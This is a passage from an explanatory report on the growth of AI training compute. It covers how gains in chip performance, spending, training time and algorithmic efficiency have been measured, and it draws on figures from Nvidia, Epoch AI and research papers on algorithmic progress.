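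| Complex instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

The process factor is only 1.10× a year, but Dally judged the process by performance per watt rather than density, as he explained in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The number of transistors has grown faster. The density of Nvidia's chips rose 1.27× a year between 2010 and 2022, a rate that gives an 11-fold increase over ten years. Designers need those transistors to build large matrix units, but Dally's split credits the resulting speed to complex instructions. Density therefore probably contributed more than 13 per cent, though the split does not show how much more.

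The sizes of the other factors also depend partly on how the gain is divided. The Next Platform, a computing news site, attributed 4× of the same 1,000-fold gain to number formats, because an 8-bit number is a quarter as long as a 32-bit one, and 100× to architecture. Dally's 16× for number formats assumes instead that each halving of length means arithmetic needs a quarter of the resources. Neither method is wrong, but The Next Platform's lowers the share of the gain attributed to number formats from 40 per cent to 20.

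Dally later extended the comparison to the B200. Slides published by the National Academies put the gain at 5,000-fold in 12 years, with 32× from number formats, 12.5× from complex instructions, 3× from the process, 2× from sparsity and 2× from die size. The last factor reflects the B200's two dies, and Dally conceded in the lecture that counting them as one GPU was a bit of a cheat. The same slides put the gain in energy efficiency at only 1,250-fold, which implies that the chip draws about four times as much power. The breakdown does not list power as a separate factor.

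The B200 also costs several times as much as the K20X, so the gain per dollar is much less than 5,000-fold. The figures are peak speeds for running a finished model, and they compare FP32 arithmetic in 2012 with sparse 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Nvidia has a commercial interest in crediting most of the gain to chip design, because it sells its own designs, while competitors can buy the same manufacturing from TSMC.

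### The same chips in different formats

Most of the thousandfold gain disappears at constant precision. Judging by the 15-fold ratio in Epoch AI's 2023 study, the H100 performs about 66 trillion FP32 operations per second without its matrix units. That is 17 times the speed of the K20X, or growth of 1.33× a year, close to the long-run trends in the table of estimates.

Comparing two chips that both have matrix units is fairer to the newer designs. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, was the first with such units, and its fastest format for training was FP16. Del Sozzo and colleagues list FP8 and FP4 speeds for the B300, from 2025. The table below gives its FP16 speed as half its FP8 speed, the usual ratio. None of the figures relies on sparsity.

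| Formats compared | V100 (trillion per second) | B300 (trillion per second) | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 and FP16 | 125 | 2,250 | 18× | 1.44× |
| FP16 and FP8 | 125 | 4,500 | 36× | 1.57× |
| FP16 and FP4 | 125 | 14,000 | 112× | 1.80× |

The B300 also has two dies to the V100's one. Per die, the gain at FP16 is ninefold, or 1.32× a year.

The right row to use depends on what developers do with the chip. If they can train equally good models in FP8, the extra speed is a real gain. If FP4 works for running models but not for training them, the last row overstates the growth in training compute. The gap is especially large for the B300, whose FP4 speed is 3.1 times its FP8 speed rather than the usual two.

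Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the popular claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or 1.9× a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it mixes number formats from FP16 down to FP4, which inflates the rate, and that formats cannot keep getting shorter.

### Peak speed and speed in use

Datasheets list a chip's peak speed, which assumes that all its arithmetic units are busy at the highest clock rate. Epoch AI reported in 2023 that AI training reaches about 20 to 70 per cent of peak speed, depending on the size of the model and how developers divide it among chips. Common supercomputing tasks may reach only 5 to 20 per cent.

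In Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the rate at which data can move between the chip and its main memory grew 1.23× a year, while FP16 speed grew 1.62×. The P100 of 2016 could do about 29 FP16 operations for each byte it read from memory. The H100 can do nearly 300, so a calculation must reuse each piece of data about ten times as often to keep the chip busy. Otherwise the arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

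Nvidia has reduced the memory bottleneck by placing stacks of fast memory next to the processor. This high-bandwidth memory is expensive, but when it first appeared in Nvidia's GPUs in 2016, it more than doubled the best bandwidth of the previous generation. Bandwidth has grown substantially since then, but over the whole period bandwidth per dollar has improved only about 8 per cent a year.

Links between chips matter because large models don't fit on a single chip. Developers split a model's matrices or layers across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results during training. According to slides from Hot Chips (2024), an annual conference on processors, Nvidia's links carried 600 gigabytes per second per GPU in the 2020 generation, 900 in the next and 1,800 in the Blackwell generation. Bandwidth between chips thus tripled in four years, or grew 1.32× a year. This helps large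 clusters, but a chip's FLOP/s doesn't measure it.

Software can raise speed without any change to the chip, and trends in peak FLOP/s don't include this gain. Dally's slides report that better software made existing A100 chips up to 2.5 times faster in standard training tests over two and a half years.

Because utilisation is low, peak FLOP/s overstates a chip's speed, but it overstates growth in speed only if utilisation falls over time. If peak speed rises tenfold while utilisation drops from 50 to 30 per cent, actual speed rises sixfold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that utilisation has risen slightly. The choice of number format can distort growth estimates more. At 40 per cent utilisation in FP16, a B300 performs 900 trillion operations per second, which is 6 per cent of its advertised FP4 speed.

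Peak FLOP/s can understate progress. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of its chips grew 2.6×. The first figure also reflects memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a trained model runs. It covers only running models, so it doesn't show that training sped up as much.

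### List price, manufacturing cost and rental price

Launch prices are the easiest chip prices to find, but large buyers negotiate theirs privately. Epoch AI therefore estimates what customers paid, and puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. In inflation-adjusted terms, the H100 offered 25 per cent more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2023, although the chip itself had not changed.

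These prices include the seller's profit. A chip designer in a strong market position can raise its prices when it releases a better product, keeping part of the gain as profit. Performance per dollar then grows more slowly when measured by purchase price than by manufacturing cost.

Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay the chips' makers as the price. On these figures, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while the GB300, Nvidia's newest chip in the data, has 2.3 times. But this compares Google's cost with Nvidia's selling price. If Google sold the TPU v6e for about two and a half times what it pays, its advantage over the GB300 would disappear.

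Epoch AI warns that its chip prices exclude servers, networks and buildings. For another of its price series, it divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server and its internal links.

For chips available only for rent, the 2023 study started from cloud prices and assumed that 40 per cent of the price was profit. For chips with a purchase price, it spread the cost over two years of use. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at its peak FP16 speed of 990 trillion operations per second for two years would do about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, or 8 × 10¹⁷ at 40 per cent utilisation. This calculation leaves out electricity, cooling and repairs, which a rental price normally covers. Rental prices rise and fall with demand, so they are better for estimating what a training run costs today than for tracking progress in hardware.

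### Koomey's law and the limit on energy efficiency

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years since 1946, or grown 1.56× a year. This trend is known as Koomey's law. After about 2000, around the time Dennard scaling began to fail, the doubling time lengthened to roughly 2.6 years, or 1.31× a year.

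The efficiency of AI chips has grown at about that slower rate, or somewhat faster. It grew 1.26× a year in FP32 up to 2023. For leading chips in FP16 it grew 1.40× a year, which includes gains from matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 1.55× a year among the most powerful Nvidia GPUs of each year. This matches the original law only because their FP16 trend includes the change in number format.

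All these estimates use a chip's thermal design power, the heat that its cooling system must be able to remove, as a stand-in for the electricity it consumes. They also exclude the power used by the rest of the data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for only about 40 per cent of the total in AI data centres.

The energy efficiency of conventional chip technology cannot rise forever. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all current chips. They added up the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging the wires that connect them and in leakage. For switching, they started from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Transistors need far more energy than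 this to work reliably.

The central estimate of the ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. The B300's specifications give 1.3 × 10¹³, so the estimated ceiling is about 370 times higher. The actual gap has hardly widened since 2023, so the two factors probably differ because the comparisons convert between number formats differently. Starting from the B300, chips would reach the ceiling in about 18 years if efficiency grew 1.4× a year, and in about 26 years at 1.26×.

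## Company spending, chip supply and the compute used to train models

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4× to 5× a year, while hardware performance per dollar has grown only 1.3× to 1.5× a year. Companies made up most of the difference by spending more on each run, using more chips for longer.

### Estimating training compute from outside

Few developers publish the training compute of their best models, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. The simplest method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 FLOP more. In total,

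C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count toward training compute.

The other method estimates compute from the chips and the training time, as in the earlier calculation for AlexNet. Meta reported 30.8 million H100 hours for the same model and a utilisation of about 40 per cent, which gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two results differ by 16 per cent, perhaps because some of the hours were used for restarts or later stages of training.

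The errors are much larger when the developer discloses little. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the model, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Both are 80 per cent ranges, with equal chances of a value above or below. The middle values and 40 per cent utilisation give about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If utilisation could be anything from 30 to 50 per cent and the three errors are independent, the 80 per cent range for compute is about 1.4 to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of more than three.

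An error of that size distorts a growth rate less, because it is spread over many years. If compute really grew 4× a year for five years and the estimate for the last model were three times too high, growth would appear to be 5× a year. A growth rate fitted to many models would change less.

### Growth since 2012

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5× a year. If that pace had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than most models of its time, so a trend that ends with it looks steep.

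Later work covers more models and finds slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100 models and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives nearly the same rate.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, OpenAI's estimate | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 |
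| Most notable models | Since 2010 | 4.1× | 5.9 |
| Frontier models | Since 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 |

The billionfold increase in training compute from AlexNet to Grok 4 also works out at about 5× a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) still puts the trend at 4× to 5× a year, but with limited data on closed models since early 2025.

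The largest models are also not always the best ones. Most of the state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of 5× a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits this pattern. Multiplying 5× a year by the growth in algorithmic efficiency therefore probably overstates how fast the effective compute of the best models has grown since 2023.

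### How much of the growth came from money

Training compute has grown 4.2× a year since 2018, and the table divides this growth among hardware spending, price-performance, training time and utilisation. The rates for training time and utilisation come from Epoch AI. The rate for price-performance, 1.35× a year, is close to the long-run trend. The rate for spending is the total divided by the other three rates.

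| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the hardware that a run occupies | 1.85× | 43% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 30% |
| Price-performance | 1.35× | 21% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 7% |

A more direct calculation gives nearly the same figure for spending. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year. If the price of each chip also grew 1.15× a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the cost of the hardware for a run grew 1.94× a year.

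Longer training costs money too, because the company can't use the chips for anything else in the meantime. The cost of a run therefore grew about 2.8× a year (1.85 × 1.53), which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth in compute.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found a slower rise. Its estimates spread the price of chips, servers and networks over the hardware's useful life, assigned each model a share based on the time it used, and added electricity. For the models that took the most compute, this cost had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with an interval of roughly 2× to 3×. GPT-4 cost about $40 million by this measure. The trend excludes research staff pay, which made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs for the four models examined more closely.

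Spending grew 2.4× a year, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in training compute. The compute bought per dollar must therefore have grown 1.75× a year, more than the price-performance and utilisation figures in the table explain. One likely reason is that developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers and matrix units during the period, a gain that price trends for a fixed number format exclude.

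Across the two calculations, spending accounted for about 60 to 75 per cent of the growth and better chips for about 20 to 33 per cent. If companies had held spending and training time at their 2018 levels, compute per run would have risen about sevenfold in five years, compared with about 1,300-fold at a growth rate of 4.2× a year.

Training time can't keep growing at 1.53× a year. After five more years, a 100-day run would last more than two years, and the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished. To keep training compute on its trend, companies will have to raise spending faster than before.

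### Spending up to 2026

Spending has sped up. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. If that figure is comparable with the $40 million for GPT-4, costs rose about 3× a year between the two releases.

Most recent data cover a company's total compute spending rather than spending on single training runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown 4× a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has grown 3× a year, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

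Many of the earlier figures came from press reports, and one can be compared with leaked company figures. The press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion and Anthropic's at just over 40 per cent of that, or about $6.5 billion. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) cites figures leaked before Anthropic's stock-market listing that put its infrastructure spending that year at $7.3 billion.

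AI developers rent much of their hardware from larger companies, whose investment has also accelerated. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. That was 118 per cent more than a year earlier, whereas Epoch AI had found steady growth of about 70 per cent a year and expected similar growth in 2026. The total includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. This spending is also becoming harder to finance, since all five companies except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in.

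More spending doesn't buy proportionally more compute when chips are scarce. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, enough to cancel most of a year's improvement in price-performance for anyone renting at the new price. Large customers can partly avoid such increases by ordering early. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026) and has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity over the next ten years.

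### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the supply of AI chips from the number each designer has sold, which it infers from revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' reports. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed total shipments of its main chips, and least confident in those for Amazon. The 90 per cent interval for a single type of chip in a single quarter usually spans a factor of about two. The count covers the five largest designers and includes chips not yet installed.

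By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI had previously estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (90 per cent interval: 2.7× to 4.1×). But that period includes the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in a year. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

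The total stock grew 2.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. By then Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which went on sale in late 2024, made up half of the world's peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's data. The estimates don't subtract retired chips, but this hardly affects the total because chips more than a few years old make up little of a stock that grows this fast.

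Google's TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Broadcom, have become a large part of the supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. That is twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter, and equal to a tenth of all the AI computing power that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

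Better chips and higher spending also both contributed to the growth in TPU computing power. Epoch AI counted about 560,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2024, with the combined computing power of only 183,000 H100s. Over the next two years, the number of chips rose by less than half, while their combined computing power rose 11-fold. But the newer chips are much more expensive. If each TPU shipped in 2026 cost Google about $11,700, as a TPU v7 did in late 2025, quarterly spending rose 4.5-fold, from $2.1 billion to $9.4 billion, and computing power per dollar rose about 2.4-fold.

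Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in the world's compute supply than of the growth in compute used for single training runs. Capital spending grows 1.7× a year and price-performance grows 1.49×, which together give the 2.5× annual growth in quarterly sales since 2024. Better chips therefore account for about 43 per cent of the growth and higher spending for 57 per cent. Training compute grew faster than the world's supply because developers also ran training for longer and gathered more of the available chips in one place.

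The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, with growth in the number of chips contributing 1.6×, according to *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the Superintelligence newsletter's summary of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Combining this with growth of 1.53× a year in training time and 1.1× in utilisation would give 4.2×, which matches the measured growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has since grown faster than 2.5× a year, doubling every seven months from August 2024, or 3.3× a year.

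### The share of the leading AI companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five leading developers used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The estimates include rented chips and exclude chips that Google and Meta use for other business.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
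| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation at the time, depending on how long installation takes, so the five's share was 38 to 51 per cent. Google and Meta owned part of the rest, which they used for other work such as recommending content or, in Google's case, rented to cloud customers. Other companies probably used the remainder for purposes such as running freely available models and generating images.

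The estimate for OpenAI has the strongest evidence because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates from the likely mix of chips that computing power rose about 17-fold over those two years, or 4.1× a year. Electrical power grew 3.1× a year, so computing power per watt grew about 1.3× a year, in line with the trend in energy efficiency.

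OpenAI could grow faster than the world's supply of computing power because it started with a small share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even with better chips. It did so in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but spending had then reached about $1 trillion a year, and a few more doublings would take up a large part of the world economy.

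### Why total compute and training runs diverge

A company's computing power can quadruple while its largest training run stays the same size, because the added computing power can go to experiments, new kinds of training and serving customers. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users.

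Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute spending to research. According to Tom's Hardware, it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of this, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Spending on serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold, to $2.38 billion, although revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, so keeping chips for research reduced its sales.

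The research share includes much work other than training. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development in one week of July, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. They don't separate training runs from experiments.

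Experiments add nothing to C, but they help to raise A, so money contributes more to effective compute than its share of C suggests.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a company's training runs shrinking while its total compute grew. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, meanwhile, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

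Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to post-training, the training that follows pretraining on text. Post-training increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods then made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training spending stays at $2 million while the pretraining spending needed for the same performance falls from $200 million to $20 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate and varies with the test.

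OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires the model to make many attempts at each task, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. It also requires suitable tasks and many trial runs. Anthropic's models were ahead at programming, and OpenAI was short of time.

The saving can't be repeated many times. If post-training starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a pace cited by Epoch AI, it catches up with pretraining in eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute doubles the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6, which OpenAI released in 2026, to use more than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data and tasks prevented it. OpenAI had enough chips for such a run. By the end of 2025, a sixth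 of its computing power could have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, if the company had been willing to take that capacity away from experiments and users.

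## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress from published models

Effective compute also depends on A, the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. Researchers have inferred A's growth from the performance of published models because datasheets and invoices don't record it. Their central estimates are mostly between 2.5× and 6× a year, but the same data would also fit much slower or faster progress.

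### How the method works

A researcher collects models with known performance, training compute and publication dates, and fits an equation to them. A simple version is

ln L = constant − b × ln C − g × t

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, t is the date in years and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficient b is the exponent of the scaling law, and g is the yearly fall in ln L when compute stays the same. Raising ln C by g ÷ b lowers the loss as much as a year of progress does, so A grows by a factor of e^(g/b) a year.

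Suppose b is 0.05 and the loss of models with equal compute falls by 5 per cent a year, so g is also about 0.05. Then g ÷ b is 1, and a year of progress is worth 2.7× as much compute. If b is 0.025 instead, the same yearly improvement is worth 7.4×. Because b is a small denominator, a modest error in it changes the answer a great deal.

### Image recognition up to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu used this approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extending an existing dataset of 124 models. The models were all tested on the same task, classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection. Few papers reported training compute, so the researchers estimated it from each network's design and length of training.

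Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so Erdil and Besiroglu fitted S-shaped curves rather than straight lines. Their equation multiplies one curve for compute by another for the number of training images, and lets both improve with time. For compute, the yearly coefficient was 0.159 and the coefficient on the logarithm of compute was 0.154, a ratio of about 1. They repeated the fit on random resamples of the data to measure the uncertainty. On average, effective compute doubled every 8.95 months (95 per cent interval 3.55 to 25.40 months), or grew 2.5× a year (1.4× to 10×).

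They then divided the improvement in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are counted, so they averaged over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value. Algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared, and compute for roughly 30 to 55 per cent. Algorithms mattered most in the early years.

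The main advantage of a fitted equation is that it doesn't require a choice of performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 per cent, but every 0.67 months for 88 per cent. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that a fit in effect averages over such targets. However, a fit needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

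### Language models up to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and did their own tests on 25 of them. They measured performance by the loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the necessary information, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper.

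The fit builds on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = L₀ + P ÷ N^α + Q ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. P, Q, α and β are constants.

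Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow over time even if the real quantities don't:

effective parameters = N × e^(n × t)

effective data = D × e^(d × t)

If d is 0.7, for example, a dataset is as useful after a year of progress as one about twice as large was before. With these substitutions, the parameter term shrinks each year to e^(−α × n) times its previous value, and the data term to e^(−β × d) times its previous value. The fit estimates the products α × n and β × d, and dividing them by α and β gives n and d.

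| | Exponent (α or β) | Yearly coefficient (α × n or β × d) | Growth rate (n or d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.90 |

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, or 0.96 a year. This gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Across 100 random resamples of the data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, equivalent to growth of 2.7× a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

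Nearly all the progress in the table appears as better use of data rather than parameters, but this split is unreliable. The 95 per cent intervals for both yearly coefficients include zero. In the resamples, one coefficient tended to rise when the other fell, so the data determine their sum much better than either coefficient alone. According to the newsletter essay from Epoch AI, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters.

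Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation. They fitted each version repeatedly, leaving out one model at a time, and checked how well it predicted that model's result. Their preferred version explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out results. It omits L₀, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. The conference version of the paper, also from 2024, has different figures, as the last two rows below show.

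| Version of the fit | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, preprint | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 | 2.7× |
| Ten best equations combined, preprint | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 | 2.9× |
| L₀ included | 8.8 | 4.2–18.7 | 2.6× |
| Repeated passes over the data counted, unclear cases dropped | 3.5 | 1.4–20.9 | 11× |
| Repeated passes counted, one pass assumed in unclear cases | 9.1 | 4.8–16.9 | 2.5× |
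| Preferred equation, conference version | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 3.9× |
| All equations combined, conference version | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 3.0× |

Most versions give roughly 3× a year, but the two that count repeated passes over the training text differ widely because they treat missing data differently. Developers sometimes train on the same text several times, and about 90 of the models had no record of how often. Dropping these models gives 11× a year, while assuming a single pass for them gives 2.5×. In the abstract of the conference version, Ho and colleagues widened the interval to about 2 to 22 months, or between 1.5× and 64× a year.

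Part of the progress came from the transformer, the network design that language models have used since 2017. In the preprint's fit, earlier designs would need 7.2× as much compute to match it, a gain equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The interval for this estimate is also wide, from 3.3× to 46×.

### The split between scaling and algorithms

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while training compute itself grew about a million-fold. Together, these increased effective compute 22-billion-fold, and training compute accounts for 58 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on algorithmic efficiency doubling about every 7.5 months. If it doubled every 8.4 months, the gain over nine years would be 7,400-fold, and training compute's share would rise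 to 61 per cent. Both estimates of algorithmic progress are extrapolations, and no comparison in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

Using Shapley values to apportion the fall in loss gives algorithms less credit, between 5 and 40 per cent. Their share shrank as companies began to build much larger models. Algorithms account for 19 per cent of the improvement from a simple 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

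These shares are based on data that end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they miss the gains from reinforcement learning that made GPT-5 possible with a smaller training run. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, while the largest recent runs have used more than 10²⁶. Anson Ho, the first author, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach also doesn't measure progress on tasks such as programming and mathematics.

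### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Newer estimates use benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, between the time when nearly every model fails it and the time when nearly every model passes.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that each model has a capability c, and that each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The model's expected score is then

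score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope s is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73 per cent. The slope is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, because scores then rise gradually with capability.

The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, a third model tested on both makes the comparison possible. To make such comparisons more reliable, the researchers included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

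The scale has no natural zero or unit, so WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

A single capability estimate hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than their overall estimates predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken. The estimates also depend on which benchmarks exist, and many of those in the sample test mathematics and reasoning. If developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, the scale will overstate progress in ordinary use.

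### Why the same data give 6×, 10× or 20× a year

The benchmark fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so Ho and colleagues needed a second equation to estimate algorithmic progress:

c = k × ln C + q

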